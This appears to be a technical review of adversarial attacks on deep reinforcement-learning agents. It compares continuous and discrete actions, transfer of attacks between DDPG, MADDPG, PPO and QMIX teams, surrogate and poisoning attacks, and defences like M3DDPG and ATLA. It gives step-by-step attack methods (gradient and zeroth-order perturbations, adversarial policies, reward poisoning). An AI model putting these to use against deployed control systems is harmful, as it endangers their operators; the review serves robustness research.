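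*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when agents learn by copying an expert, their errors can grow exponentially with episode length if actions are continuous, even in systems that look harmless, but at most polynomially if actions are discrete. These errors come from imperfect copying, so the theorem doesn't measure what an attacker can do.

Mistakes in discrete actions can also spread, especially through a team. The path-finding agents in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* choose discrete moves, and their team almost always failed under attack. One agent's wrong move blocks a neighbour, and then the whole team gets stuck.

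### When actions have no distance

An attacker who changes actions directly can make a small change only if there is a defined distance between actions. SAJA could shift each component of a predator's push by 0.05, but a discrete action such as "shoot the third enemy" can only be swapped for a different action.

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, distinguish two kinds of interference. In one, an adversarial action replaces the agent's own with probability α. In the other, which applies only to continuous actions, the adversary adds a perturbation to the agent's action. It is hard to match a value of α to a perturbation size. With actions between −1 and 1, replacing one action in ten with the opposite extreme can change the action by 0.2 on average, four times as much as adding 0.05 at every step, but it leaves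 the other nine actions unchanged. Replacement can at least be applied with the same α to discrete and continuous actions.

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) gets around the problem another way, by adding noise to MADDPG's action probabilities and passing the result to the critic. The distance between two sets of probabilities can be measured even when the distance between two actions can't, although the environment still receives one whole action. An attack can also turn a continuous action range into discrete regions. Wu and colleagues' survey describes one called LcBT, which arranges these regions in a tree and searches it for harmful actions.

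Some discrete actions have a natural order, such as 20 levels of battery charging. Shifting the action by one level is then a small attack, so the number of changed actions is a poor measure of the damage.

### Saturated outputs

Many continuous actors end in tanh, which flattens as its output nears −1 or 1. Its slope at action a is 1 − a², which *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026) notes is 0.19 at |a| = 0.9 and only 0.02 at 0.99. The attacker's gradient is multiplied by this slope, so a saturated actor can appear insensitive to its observation.

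Whether a saturated policy is really insensitive depends on how it became saturated. Adding a constant 2.7 to z in the example raises it to 3 and the action to 0.995. An attack with a budget of 0.05 then lowers z only to 2.75 and the action to 0.992, so the constant does protect the policy. Multiplying both weights by ten also gives z = 3, but the same attack budget then lowers z to 0.5 and the action to 0.462. The gradient at the clean observation predicts a fall in the action of about 0.025, and the true fall is more than 20 times as large.

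FGSM would still find this attack, because it uses only the gradient's sign and the tanh slope is never negative. It has trouble when the slope is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, or when an action has several components and the saturated ones add almost nothing to the summed gradient. The attacker can avoid both problems by targeting z, the value before the tanh. An attacker who alters the action itself, after the tanh, faces neither problem.

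Saturation is common enough to matter. In *Beyond Distributions* (2025), 46.4% of the pre-tanh actions sampled from a trained SAC agent fell where the slope of tanh is below 0.05. SAC has a stochastic actor but, like DDPG, learns from a replay buffer. Random noise is a particularly poor test of such agents because small noise added before the tanh leaves a saturated action almost exactly at its limit, as *Striving for Simplicity and Performance in Off-Policy DRL* (2019) notes.

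A saturated victim may also be badly trained, in which case an attack can't lower its performance much. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) found that the average size of the actions stayed near 1 throughout failed training runs, and attributed the failure of DDPG agents to vanishing gradients.

### How MADDPG handles discrete actions

MADDPG trains its actors with $\nabla_aQ$, the gradient of the critic's estimate with respect to the action. This gradient isn't defined for discrete actions, so Lowe and colleagues used the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, which *Revisiting the Gumbel-Softmax in MADDPG* (Tilbury, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023) examines in detail.

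The actor gives each action i a score $\zeta_i$. The method adds a random number $g_i$ from the Gumbel distribution to each score and computes

$$y_i=\frac{\exp\big((\zeta_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\zeta_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

Taking the action with the highest $\zeta_i+g_i$ would draw each action with its softmax probability. The formula replaces that choice with a smooth mixture of the actions, and the temperature τ sets how smooth it is. Suppose the noisy scores for left and right are 1.2 and 0.5. At τ = 1 the mixture is 67% left and 33% right. At τ = 0.1 it is 99.9% left, which is close to choosing a single action, but most gradients are then nearly zero and a few are very large.

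MADDPG uses a "straight-through" version, in which the agent takes the single highest-scoring action but the gradient is computed as if it had taken the mixture. This biases the gradient, more so at high temperatures. Tilbury and colleagues found that the original code sets the temperature τ to 1. They tested other estimators on nine grid-world tasks. These made no significant difference on the easier tasks, but the best one raised the maximum return by 55% on a warehouse task with four agents.

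They didn't test attacks, but an attacker can use the relaxation to obtain gradients from a discrete MADDPG team. These gradients may be uninformative, because the critic has learned from whole actions and not from mixtures of "left" and "right". When there are few actions, trying them all is more reliable. Three predators with five moves each have only 125 joint actions, so the attacker can find the worst one and then alter the observations to induce it. With ten predators, there are nearly ten million. The relaxation also makes MADDPG poorly suited to comparing discrete and continuous actions, because only the discrete version trains with a biased gradient.

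### Attacks on continuous control

Early attacks on deep reinforcement learning mostly targeted agents with discrete actions. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, by Weng, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), attacked agents with continuous actions in four MuJoCo tasks, which used a cart balancing a pole, a swimming fish, a walker and a humanoid. The attacker first learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, then uses it to choose perturbations that lead to bad states. This lowered rewards and drove agents into unsafe states more effectively than attacks without a model.

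Continuous actions suit this approach because the attacker's gradient can pass through them. With discrete actions, the gradient stops at the choice of action, so the attacker has to try different actions or use a continuous relaxation. c-MBA later applied the idea to teams of agents, and *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) still uses a learned model to attack robot controllers. Weng and colleagues had no discrete agents for comparison, so their result shows that looking ahead helps against continuous agents, but not whether those agents are easier to attack than discrete ones.

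### DQN and DDPG on the highway

In *Zeroth-Order Optimization Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Lane Changing Algorithms*, Zhang, Azad and colleagues (2023) attacked a discrete-action DQN agent and a continuous-action DDPG agent in the same highway simulator. (This is not the group that developed MAD and Robust Sarsa.) The DQN agent chose among five actions: change lane left or right, accelerate, slow down or do nothing. The DDPG agent set the acceleration and steering angle itself.

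The attacker could query the policy but not compute its gradient. It estimated the gradient by changing the observation slightly in random directions u and measuring the change in a loss f:

$$\hat g\propto\sum_u\frac{f(x+\mu u)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u.$$

It then moved the observation against the sign of this estimate, for up to 100 rounds per driving step. The loss combined the distance from a target action with the size of the perturbation. The attack set no fixed limit on the perturbation's size, but Zhang, Azad and colleagues tuned it to keep changes within 0.2, which they equate with a 10% deviation from the original value.

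Averaged over 100 episodes, the DQN agent's reward fell under attack from 310.58 to 108.22, and the DDPG agent's from 232.78 to 45.44. Which agent lost more depends on the measure, since DDPG lost a larger share of its reward (80% against 65%) but DQN lost more points (202 against 187).

The agents also differ in more than their action spaces. DQN has no actor, and it trained for 20,000 steps while DDPG trained for 120,000. Simple controllers handled the DQN agent's steering, so a wrong decision still produced an orderly lane change, but the DDPG agent had no such controllers. The attacker tried to make the DQN car accelerate and stay in its lane, but tried to make the DDPG car turn right at full throttle, which would be dangerous for any driver.

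Zhang, Azad and colleagues don't report a control experiment that directly forces each car to take the target action at every step, which would show how much of the damage comes from the choice of target. They also don't report a control with random noise.

### Other comparisons

*RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark of attacks and defences, similarly doesn't isolate the effect of continuous actions. On a simulated moon landing, SAC was particularly vulnerable to PGD, which the paper attributes to gradient attacks being able to exploit smooth, continuous policies. But the discrete agent was a DQN, so the two agents differed in algorithm as well as action type. The PPO agent doesn't help separate these effects because it barely outperformed a random policy, and some attacks improved its score.

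Two studies keep PPO fixed but change the task. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports successful attacks on PPO in both a continuous driving task and the discrete game Pong. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) attacks robots controlled by PPO and concludes that its attacks "behave similarly in both discrete and continuous action spaces". These results are evidence against a large general difference between continuous and discrete actions, though robot tasks and video games also differ in many other ways.

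### One algorithm with both kinds of action

At least one study tests the same algorithm with discrete and continuous actions on the same task, although in a single-agent setting. Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024), in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents to charge and discharge a building's battery in CityLearn, a simulator based on recorded weather and electricity data. One PPO agent chose among 20 levels, another set a continuous rate, and a SAC agent also used continuous actions.

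Ordinary attacks changed about 99% of the discrete agent's actions but did little harm, often because the agent only charged the battery slightly more or less. Broda-Milian and colleagues therefore designed an attack that tries to turn charging into discharging and vice versa. It compares the highest charging score with the highest discharging score for the discrete agent, and y with −y for a continuous output y.

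They then ran PGD with a budget of 0.03 on most inputs, small enough to pass one statistical test for tampering. The attack raised the building's costs by the following amounts, where 1 is the cost without any controller:

| Measure | PPO, discrete | PPO, continuous | SAC, continuous |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Electricity consumption | 0.025 | 0.104 | 0.085 |
| Daily peaks | 0.060 | 0.093 | 0.273 |
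| Ramping (abrupt changes in demand) | 0.142 | 0.156 | 0.123 |

With discrete actions, PPO's extra electricity consumption was about three-quarters lower and its extra daily peaks were about a third lower. Ramping hardly differed, and SAC did better on it than the discrete agent.

Even in this comparison, the agents differ in more than their type of action. The continuous PPO agent repeatedly learned not to use the battery, and it needed 80 times as many training episodes as the discrete agent and a different reward function to reach similar electricity consumption. Each agent also has only one reported result, without error bars, so part of the gap could come from the particular agents trained rather than the type of action.

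The discrete agent's advantage more likely comes from what the two networks learned than from rounding alone, since the discrete network scores 20 options and the continuous one produces a single number. If levels are 0.1 apart and an attack shifts a continuous output by 0.03, rounding removes the shift about 70% of the time and increases it to 0.1 the other 30%, so the average shift is still 0.03. Rounding the trained continuous agent's output to 20 levels and attacking it again would test this explanation.

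The discrete agent was also vulnerable to larger changes. When the attacker trained a second agent to pick the worst action and made changes about ten times as large, electricity consumption rose from 0.88 to 3.27.

No comparable test on a team seems to exist. MAPPO would suit such a test better than MADDPG because it can train with discrete or continuous actions without a relaxation. In the chase, one team of predators could choose among five moves, while predators on another team could directly set the two numbers that define their push.

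## Does an attack built against one algorithm work on another?

An attacker who cannot inspect a team of DDPG predators could train their own PPO predators, design an attack on those, and then try it on the DDPG team. Related experiments suggest that transferred attacks often do real damage, sometimes as much as attacks designed for the victim. For DDPG, MADDPG and PPO, however, the only tests below that use the same attack on more than one of these algorithms are poisoning tests.

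### Four things called transfer

"Transfer" can mean at least four things, and success in one is weak evidence for the others.

An attacker can reuse a perturbation by computing the change δ that misleads one actor and adding it to another actor's observation. An attacker can also reuse an adversarial policy, for example by sending a prey trained against one team of predators to play against a different team. In a surrogate attack, the attacker builds a copy of a particular victim, computes perturbations on the copy and applies them to the original. Finally, an attacker can reuse a poisoning scheme by corrupting a new learner's rewards or records according to the same rule.

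Two other claims can be mistaken for evidence of transfer between algorithms. Some papers on cooperative teams use "transfer" to mean computing a perturbation with one agent's weights and copying it to teammates in similar positions. This saves computation, but the same algorithm trained all the teammates, so it doesn't show whether the attack works on other algorithms. Researchers also call an attack general when it can target many kinds of victim. Peng and colleagues, for instance, describe their neutral-agent attack as suitable for both value-based and policy-optimisation victims. But the attacker still has to train neutral agents against each new victim, so the attack can be general even if agents trained against one algorithm don't work against another.

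A transfer test also needs the right baseline. When SAJA attacked all three FACMAC predators, the average reward was 194.66 without an attack, 177.22 under random noise on states and actions, and 175.38 under SAJA. Suppose perturbations built for some other team did no more harm here than the noise. They would still achieve 17.44/19.28, or 90%, of the damage of the purpose-built attack, although nothing specific to the attack had carried over. A better score measures damage beyond that of noise:

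$$T=\frac{J_{\text{noise}}-J_{\text{borrowed}}}{J_{\text{noise}}-J_{\text{own}}},$$

where each J is the new victim's average reward under that attack. T is 1 if the borrowed attack does as much harm as one built for this victim, and 0 if it does no more than noise. In the SAJA example the denominator is only 1.84 points, less than the uncertainty in the rewards, so the experiment could not measure transfer at all.

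### Why a perturbation can carry over

Two networks trained on the same task can have very different weights and still respond similarly to changes in an observation. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the victim's loss, whose gradient with respect to four observed numbers is (3, −2, 1, 0.5). The attacker can't see this gradient, but has a surrogate whose gradient at the same observation is (1, −1, −1, 2). FGSM on the surrogate moves the four numbers by ε in the directions (+, −, −, +). To a first approximation, this raises the victim's loss by

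$$(3+2-1+0.5)\,\varepsilon=4.5\,\varepsilon.$$

With the victim's own gradient the attacker would get 6.5ε, so the surrogate achieves 69% of the possible effect.

The surrogate is a poor copy of the victim because its gradient has one wrong sign and is largest for the input that matters least to the victim. The attack still works because FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, and these are correct for the inputs to which the victim is most sensitive. If w is the share of the victim's total sensitivity that falls on inputs with the wrong sign, the attack achieves a fraction 1 − 2w of the possible effect. Here w = 1/6.5, or about 15%. If an attacker guesses the signs at random, w is 50% on average, so the average effect is zero in this approximation.

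The attack's effect also depends on the norm used to limit the perturbation. If the attacker has a Euclidean budget and moves along the surrogate's gradient, the sizes of the gradient's components matter, and the effect falls to 50% of the maximum. If the attacker uses the whole budget on one number and chooses it from the surrogate's gradient, they change the fourth, which achieves only 0.5 out of a possible 3, or 17%.

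Two similar actors can also respond to a change in the observation in the same way but be harmed by opposite changes in action. If the victim goes left round an obstacle and the surrogate goes right, a change that pushes both further left drives the surrogate into the obstacle but only makes the victim take a slightly wider turn. Two successful training runs can easily settle on different routes like this, even with the same algorithm.

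### Perturbations moved between Atari agents

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tested whether perturbations could be reused against other policies, using single agents playing four Atari games. They trained the agents with DQN, TRPO (the predecessor of PPO) and A3C, which, like PPO, is an actor-critic method with a stochastic actor. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starts and kept up to three of the best.

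They ran FGSM on one policy and applied the resulting perturbations to another policy's inputs. In one version, the same algorithm had trained both policies, so the attacker lacked only the victim's random initialization. In the other, different algorithms had trained them. They tried every pairing and averaged the victim's score over ten games.

The attacks became weaker as the attacker knew less. Perturbations from another policy trained with the same algorithm did less harm than white-box ones, and perturbations from a different algorithm did less still. But in most games, perturbations from a different algorithm still lowered the score significantly, especially at larger budgets.

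The exception was an attack that changes a few pixels a lot. Each policy takes four frames of 84 × 84 pixels as input, or 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. Changing every number by 0.001 adds up to a total change of about 28. The attacker can instead concentrate that total on the most influential pixels, pushing them to black or white. For most games and algorithms, these perturbations did almost as much harm when they were built against a different algorithm as when they were built against the victim itself.

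Concentrated changes can transfer better, unlike in the four-number example, probably because a large change can create a false object instead of exploiting a quirk of one network. In Pong, the best such perturbation drew a fake ball below the real one, and any policy that has learned to play Pong will respond to a ball. Someone attacking a predator could similarly combine 16 changes of 0.02 into one change of 0.32 to shift the prey's apparent position. That might mislead a DDPG and a PPO predator equally, but it would be easier for an operator to notice.

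The cross-algorithm test was easier than a real attack in that all three algorithms used the same network architecture and processed images, so only the training method and learned weights differed. The results are from 2017 and concern discrete actions and images. They make transfer between a PPO actor and a value-based agent plausible, but don't show how perturbations would carry over to DDPG's continuous actions.

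### A borrowed critic

Zhou and Liu report a test on StarCraft teams in which they transferred their attack's critic from one algorithm to another. The attack, RTCA, uses a SARSA critic to choose which agents to attack and which actions to aim for, then takes a gradient step on the victims' own networks to induce those actions. In the test, the critic learned from the play of a QMIX team and guided an attack on a VDN team, or the other way round. VDN (value decomposition network) is a simpler relative of QMIX that adds up the agents' values instead of passing them through a mixing network.

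The table gives the percentage of games the victims won. The victims have eight Marines on the first map, two Stalkers and three Zealots on the second, and three Stalkers and five Zealots on the third.

| Victims and map | One agent attacked: own critic | One agent attacked: borrowed critic | Two agents attacked: own critic | Two agents attacked: borrowed critic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| QMIX, 8 Marines | 84 | 81 | 29 | 48 |
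| VDN, 8 Marines | 68 | 29 | 6 | 10 |
| QMIX, 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots | 52 | 55 | 10 | 3 |
| VDN, 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots | 52 | 48 | 6 | 0 |
| QMIX, 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots | 32 | 48 | 0 | 3 |
| VDN, 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots | 6 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

On average, the victims won 29% of games against attacks guided by a critic trained on their own play and 28% against attacks guided by a borrowed critic. Each figure comes from only 32 games, so most of the individual differences could be chance. The clearest difference was with one VDN Marine under attack, where the borrowed critic cut the win rate to 29%, compared with 68% for the team's own critic.

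How the critic was trained seems to matter more than whose play it learned from. Zhou and Liu also guided the attack with the joint value function from the victims' own training. Against VDN, this left the victims winning 45% of games on average, while the borrowed SARSA critic left them winning 17%. Against QMIX, the two were about equally effective, with victims winning 37% and 40% of games.

Zhou and Liu conclude that the critic has considerable promise for black-box attacks, but the gradient step still needed the victim's own weights, and that step caused most of the drop in wins. Without an attack, the teams won 93% of games on average. Plain FGSM against randomly chosen agents, with no critic, reduced this to 39%, and adding a borrowed critic removed about another 10 points. The test therefore shows that knowledge of which joint actions are harmful can transfer between two closely related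 algorithms, but not that the perturbations can.

### Borrowed opponents

An adversarial policy never uses the victim's gradients, so it can transfer differently from attacks that do. It works on a new victim if that victim handles the same situations badly.

In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lim and Soh (2022) tested this with a simulated robot that must load two boxes onto a cart while a human walks on the other side of a road. Neither can cross, so the human can affect the robot only by being seen. The robot observes the exact positions of everything, as the predators do. Lim and Soh trained five robots with PPO, changing only the random seed, alongside a human who took random steps. They then trained three adversarial humans for each robot.

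With the random human, all five robots scored close to the maximum of 6. Some adversaries made a robot stop moving just by loitering near the edge of the map. In the worst case, the robot's average score fell by 126%, to below zero, because it loses 0.005 points at every step until it finishes.

Adversaries also harmed robots they had not trained against. One trained against the fourth robot lowered the third robot's average score by 6.05 points. It also harmed the second robot more than the adversaries trained against that robot did. Those adversaries could have learned the same behaviour, so their training must have missed a better attack. The transferred adversaries also had more chances to succeed, because each robot faced twelve of them and only three adversaries trained against it.

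The robots probably shared a weakness because their experience had the same gap. A human who takes random steps covers little ground, so the robots rarely encountered one near the edge. When Lim and Soh trained new robots with a human who walked further in each direction, the adversaries no longer had a clear effect, and average scores were at least 5.27. A DDPG robot trained next to the random human would have had the same gap, so an adversary might also transfer to it. But Lim and Soh trained all the robots in this experiment with PPO, and they leave open whether the weakness is specific to PPO or a more general problem with neural network policies.

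#### Prey against unfamiliar predators

Ma and colleagues trained adversarial prey against MADDPG predators, then tested them in several unfamiliar conditions, some of which changed only the prey's view. Prey that had trained with 25%, 50% or 75% of their view masked did well at the other two levels, but transfer was weaker to and from a complete view or no view at all. Attacks also transferred between different limits on how far the prey could see. The predators were the same throughout these tests, so the results show only that the attack tolerates changes in the attacker's sensors.

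Another test comes closer to measuring transfer between victims. The predators' operator kept a pool of policies, and the attacker had access to only a third of them. Averaged over 30 settings, the attack lost about 13% of its effect, though individual results ranged from a 43% loss to a 10% gain. If the attack lost nothing against the policies the attacker could access, and the operator used the whole pool equally, it lost about 19% against the others, which would be good transfer within one algorithm.

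The attack transferred much worse to the scripted predators described earlier. In all five settings, these predators caught the adversarial prey more often than randomly moving prey, most clearly in the forest task (0.439 against 0.304). Ma and colleagues explain that the adversarial prey always move at full speed, which makes accidental collisions more likely, and that the prey lose the ability to dodge a nearby predator.

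A predator trained with DDPG or PPO falls between these cases because it is a learned policy, like the MADDPG predators, but may hunt differently. Ma and colleagues trained new prey for each algorithm, so their results don't show how well prey trained against DDPG predators would do against MADDPG predators, or the reverse.

### Copying the victim

An attacker can train a surrogate to imitate the victim instead of relying on an unrelated policy to resemble it. Liu and colleagues did this with behavioural cloning for their compromised teammates. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a more elaborate form of imitation in an attack called AdapAM.

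For each agent in the team, the attacker trains two networks, a surrogate that imitates the agent and a discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell the real agent's actions from the surrogate's, and the surrogate learns to produce actions that the discriminator classifies as the agent's. The attacker needs recordings of what the agents observed and did, but doesn't need to know their weights or which algorithm trained them.

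A separate policy, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses one agent at each step and then a harmful action ã for it. The attacker uses the surrogate to find an observation õ close to the true one, o, that produces this action, by minimising

$$\|o-\tilde o\|+\max\Big(\max_{a\ne\tilde a}Z(a\mid\tilde o)-Z(\tilde a\mid\tilde o),\,0\Big).$$

Here Z(a|õ) is the surrogate's score for action a. The first term keeps the change small, and the second is zero once no other action scores higher than ã.

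AdapAM worked well against QMIX teams. In the four StarCraft and football tasks with fewer than ten agents, it cut the win rate from 100% to 0% while disturbing only one agent at a time. In a battle of 27 Marines against 30, the win rate fell from 94% to 28%. In cooperative navigation, the reward fell from −547 to −1,059.

These victims had learned with QMIX and the surrogates by imitation, so AdapAM does transfer perturbations between networks trained by different methods. But the surrogate had learned to imitate this particular team, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could instead use a team trained from scratch with another algorithm. Chen and colleagues also didn't attack any DDPG, MADDPG or PPO teams.

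AdapAM beat the attack by Lin and colleagues, which uses the victim's own network but always targets the same agent. Under that attack, the team won 32% of its games on the map with eight Marines. AdapAM also chooses its targets better, so using a surrogate may still weaken it. A cleaner test would be to give AdapAM's selection policy the victim's real gradients and measure the extra damage, but none of the four baselines does this.

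#### What a good imitation can miss

A surrogate that copies the victim's every action can still have the wrong gradients. Suppose two observed numbers are always equal in normal play, and the victim's action depends only on the second. A surrogate that uses only the first will match the victim on every recording of normal play. An attacker who follows the surrogate's gradients will change only the first number, and the victim's action won't change. More recordings of normal play won't fix this, but recordings in which the two numbers differ would.

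The formula above leaves little room for such errors. An attack using it stops raising the harmful action's score once that score equals the next best in the surrogate, so a small difference between the networks could lead the victim to choose another action. Replacing the 0 in the formula with −κ would require the harmful action to win by a margin κ. This would probably improve transfer, but it would need larger perturbations.

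The attacker also needs more access than the term "black-box" implies. AdapAM's selection policy observes the environment's state, and its training uses the team's reward. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can take full control of the chosen agent's actions during training and is limited to acting through the agent's observations only afterwards. Someone who only records a deployed team could train the surrogates but would need another way to choose the harmful actions.

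### Attacks that don't model the victim

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses no surrogate policy. Its Align attack makes teammates see the same situation differently, for example by giving each predator a different position for the prey. The attacker needs only the agents' observations, not their actions or rewards.

The attacker trains a network f to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates. The prediction error is

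$$J(\mathbf o)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|f(o_{-i})-o_i\big\|^2,$$

where $o_{-i}$ stands for the teammates' observations. The attacker then uses PGD to find changes within the budget that make this error as large as possible. Suppose two predators measure the prey's position on the same scale and see it at 0.50 and 0.49, and f simply predicts that both should see the same value. With ε = 0.1, the attack shifts the first reading to 0.60 and the second to 0.39, which widens the gap from 0.01 to 0.21.

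The main experiments trained f on 5,000 steps of play, but 1,000 steps worked about as well, and 100,000 brought no visible improvement. A single gradient step was often enough. The victims in the main results were MAPPO teams on 22 tasks in which agents gathered food, moved warehouse shelves or fought in StarCraft. Align lowered the team's return in all three groups of tasks and was particularly effective when all the agents had to surround the food together. It also slowed teams down in four food-gathering tasks, making episodes 6 to 34% longer at ε = 0.1 and 79 to 227% longer at ε = 0.5.

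The attacker doesn't need to know whether DDPG, MADDPG or PPO trained the team, because f models the observations and not the policy. However, f doesn't show the attacker which numbers in the observations the victim relies on. Align might create a large disagreement about an obstacle that no agent is near, so how much the attack does harm still depends on the team.

#### Orthogonal perturbations

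A second version, the Hadamard attack, doesn't even need the observations. The attacker adds +ε or −ε to at least half of the numbers each agent observes, in patterns that are orthogonal from one agent to the next. For three agents with four observed numbers each, the perturbations could be

$$\begin{pmatrix}\varepsilon&\varepsilon&\varepsilon&\varepsilon\\ \varepsilon&-\varepsilon&\varepsilon&-\varepsilon\\ \varepsilon&\varepsilon&-\varepsilon&-\varepsilon\end{pmatrix}.$$

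Any two rows have the same sign in half of the columns and opposite signs in the other half, so the products of their paired entries add up to zero. The attack builds these patterns only in lengths that are powers of two and leaves the rest of the observation unchanged, so it changes 64 of the 71 numbers in the smallest warehouse observations but only 8 of 15 in half of the food-gathering tasks.

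In most of the food-gathering tasks where agents saw only part of the grid, Hadamard did at least as much damage as Align, and it was also effective in the warehouse. In several StarCraft tasks, it did hardly more damage than random noise.

Hadamard may work partly because it changes each number it alters by the full budget. The random baselines (uniform, normal, exponential and time-correlated noise) generally don't. A fairer baseline would change the same numbers by the full budget, but with independent random signs. These random patterns would also be nearly orthogonal. With 64 changed numbers, the cosine between two of them has a standard deviation of only 0.125, and a cosine of 0 means exactly orthogonal. If random signs did as much damage as Hadamard, exact orthogonality would not be the reason for its success. This comparison is worth making because random sign noise performed strongly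 compared with SAJA's gradients.

### Reusing a poisoning scheme

The most direct evidence about DDPG and PPO comes from poisoning attacks. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the attacker used the same two penalty rules against DDPG, PPO, TD3 and SAC without knowing which algorithm the victim used. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* also includes DDPG and PPO as victims.

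A poisoning scheme can reasonably be expected to work on other algorithms. Xu and colleagues' penalties depend on a randomly generated policy, not on the victim's network, so any algorithm that learns to avoid low rewards will respond to them, and the attacker doesn't have to match the victim's gradients. The damage still varies between learners. Rathbun and colleagues' backdoor worked better on TD3 than on PPO, and when An and colleagues put the same kinds of badly driven cars among three PPO-based teams, the teams' losses differed widely.

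An attacker could also reuse the corrupted data rather than the rule. If they copied poisoned records from one DDPG replay buffer into another, the new learner would train on them. A MADDPG team could likewise train on poisoned records from another MADDPG team, if each record contained every agent's observation and action. PPO has no replay buffer, so the attacker would have to interfere while the agent was playing.

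Both reward-poisoning studies attacked single agents, so they give no direct evidence on whether an attack tuned on a MADDPG team would work equally well on a MAPPO team.

### Between DDPG, MADDPG and PPO

None of these experiments tests whether a perturbation or an adversarial policy built against one of DDPG, MADDPG and PPO works on a victim trained with another. The closest result for perturbations is from Huang and colleagues, who transferred them between TRPO, A3C and DQN, but their victims were single agents with discrete actions. For adversarial policies, Lim and Soh changed only the seed. Chen and colleagues aimed their surrogate attack at QMIX teams, and Zhou and Liu exchanged critics from two value-based algorithms.

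Attacks seem likely to transfer most easily between DDPG and MADDPG. After training, both use a deterministic actor that maps 16 input numbers to a two-component force, so the actors differ only in what they learned. MADDPG predators may divide up the chase in a way that DDPG predators don't. If so, a perturbation that sends one MADDPG predator out of position would do less harm to a DDPG team.

A PPO actor that plays its mean action also has the same inputs and outputs. Many implementations rescale observations, but an FGSM perturbation computed in the original units keeps its direction, because dividing an input by a positive number changes the size of its gradient but not the sign. The attacker does have to set ε in those original units.

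The critic might be the most useful component to transfer between algorithms. MAPPO doesn't train a critic that scores actions, but an attacker could fit one to a MADDPG team's play in the same task and use it to find joint actions that would hurt the MAPPO team. The QMIX and VDN results make this plausible. The attacker would still need the MAPPO actors, or good copies of them, to find false observations that would make the team take those actions.

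## Which defences hold against these attacks?

Most defences expose agents to simulated attacks during training, so their value depends on whether training against one attack also helps against others. The main alternative is to leave the agents unchanged and monitor them for abnormal behaviour.

### M3DDPG

Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, changed MADDPG's training to make agents less dependent on the particular teammates and opponents they train with. Their algorithm, M3DDPG, trains each agent i as if all the others will choose the actions that hurt it most. The critic's target becomes

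$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\min_{a'_j,\,j\ne i}Q_i'(\mathbf x',a_1',\dots,a_N'),\qquad a_i'=\mu_i'(o_i').$$

Finding the true minimum over continuous actions would take too long, so M3DDPG approximates it. It starts from the actions the other actors would choose and moves each one by a single gradient step:

$$a_j'=\mu_j'(o_j')-\eta_j\frac{g_j}{\|g_j\|},\qquad g_j=\nabla_{a_j}Q_i'(\mathbf x',a_1',\dots,a_N').$$

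The actor's update shifts the other agents' recorded actions in the same way. Setting the step length η to zero gives ordinary MADDPG, while a large η can prevent the agents from learning. Li and colleagues chose η from 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and found that using smaller steps for teammates than for opponents could also help.

The method needs a critic that takes the joint action as input, because $g_j$ measures how agent i's value changes with another agent's action. Independent DDPG and MAPPO can't provide this gradient because their critics don't take other agents' actions as input.

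A single gradient step finds only harmful actions close to the current ones. Suppose predator 1's value falls slightly if predator 2 drifts left, but collapses if predator 2 turns hard right into its path. The step moves predator 2 slightly left, so training never covers the collision. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may still do badly against opponents with very different strategies.

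M3DDPG was tested on four particle tasks: a chase, physical deception, keep-away (two agents push an adversary off a landmark) and covert communication (two agents exchange a message that an eavesdropper tries to read). In all four, the cooperating agents scored highest when they had trained with M3DDPG and their opponent with MADDPG, and lowest when the algorithms were swapped. The defence therefore did not visibly reduce performance against an ordinary opponent.

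Li and colleagues then froze the cooperating agents and used DDPG to train a new adversary only to lower their reward. M3DDPG agents kept a higher reward than MADDPG agents in every task. This was a demanding test because the attacker could adapt to the finished defence, but it covered only attacks by opponents. M3DDPG never gives an actor a false observation in training, so there is little reason to expect it to protect against altered sensor readings. SAJA, which alters observations as well as actions, caused larger percentage drops in reward for M3DDPG teams than for undefended MADDPG teams.

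### ATLA and PAAD

ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) defends against altered observations. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), the adversary is a second network that receives the true observation and outputs a false one. The adversary first learns to lower the agent's reward while the agent stays fixed. The agent then learns to do well despite the false observations while the adversary stays fixed, and the two stages repeat. ATLA suits PPO because it doesn't need an action-value critic, and PPO can train both networks.

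For a predator, ATLA's adversary has to learn how to set 16 observed numbers. PAAD instead uses the two-part attacker from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, whose learned policy only has to choose a direction d for the action, or two numbers, and leaves the false observation to a gradient calculation. For a deterministic actor, a simplified version of that calculation is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ d\cdot\big(\mu(o+\delta)-\mu(o)\big).$$

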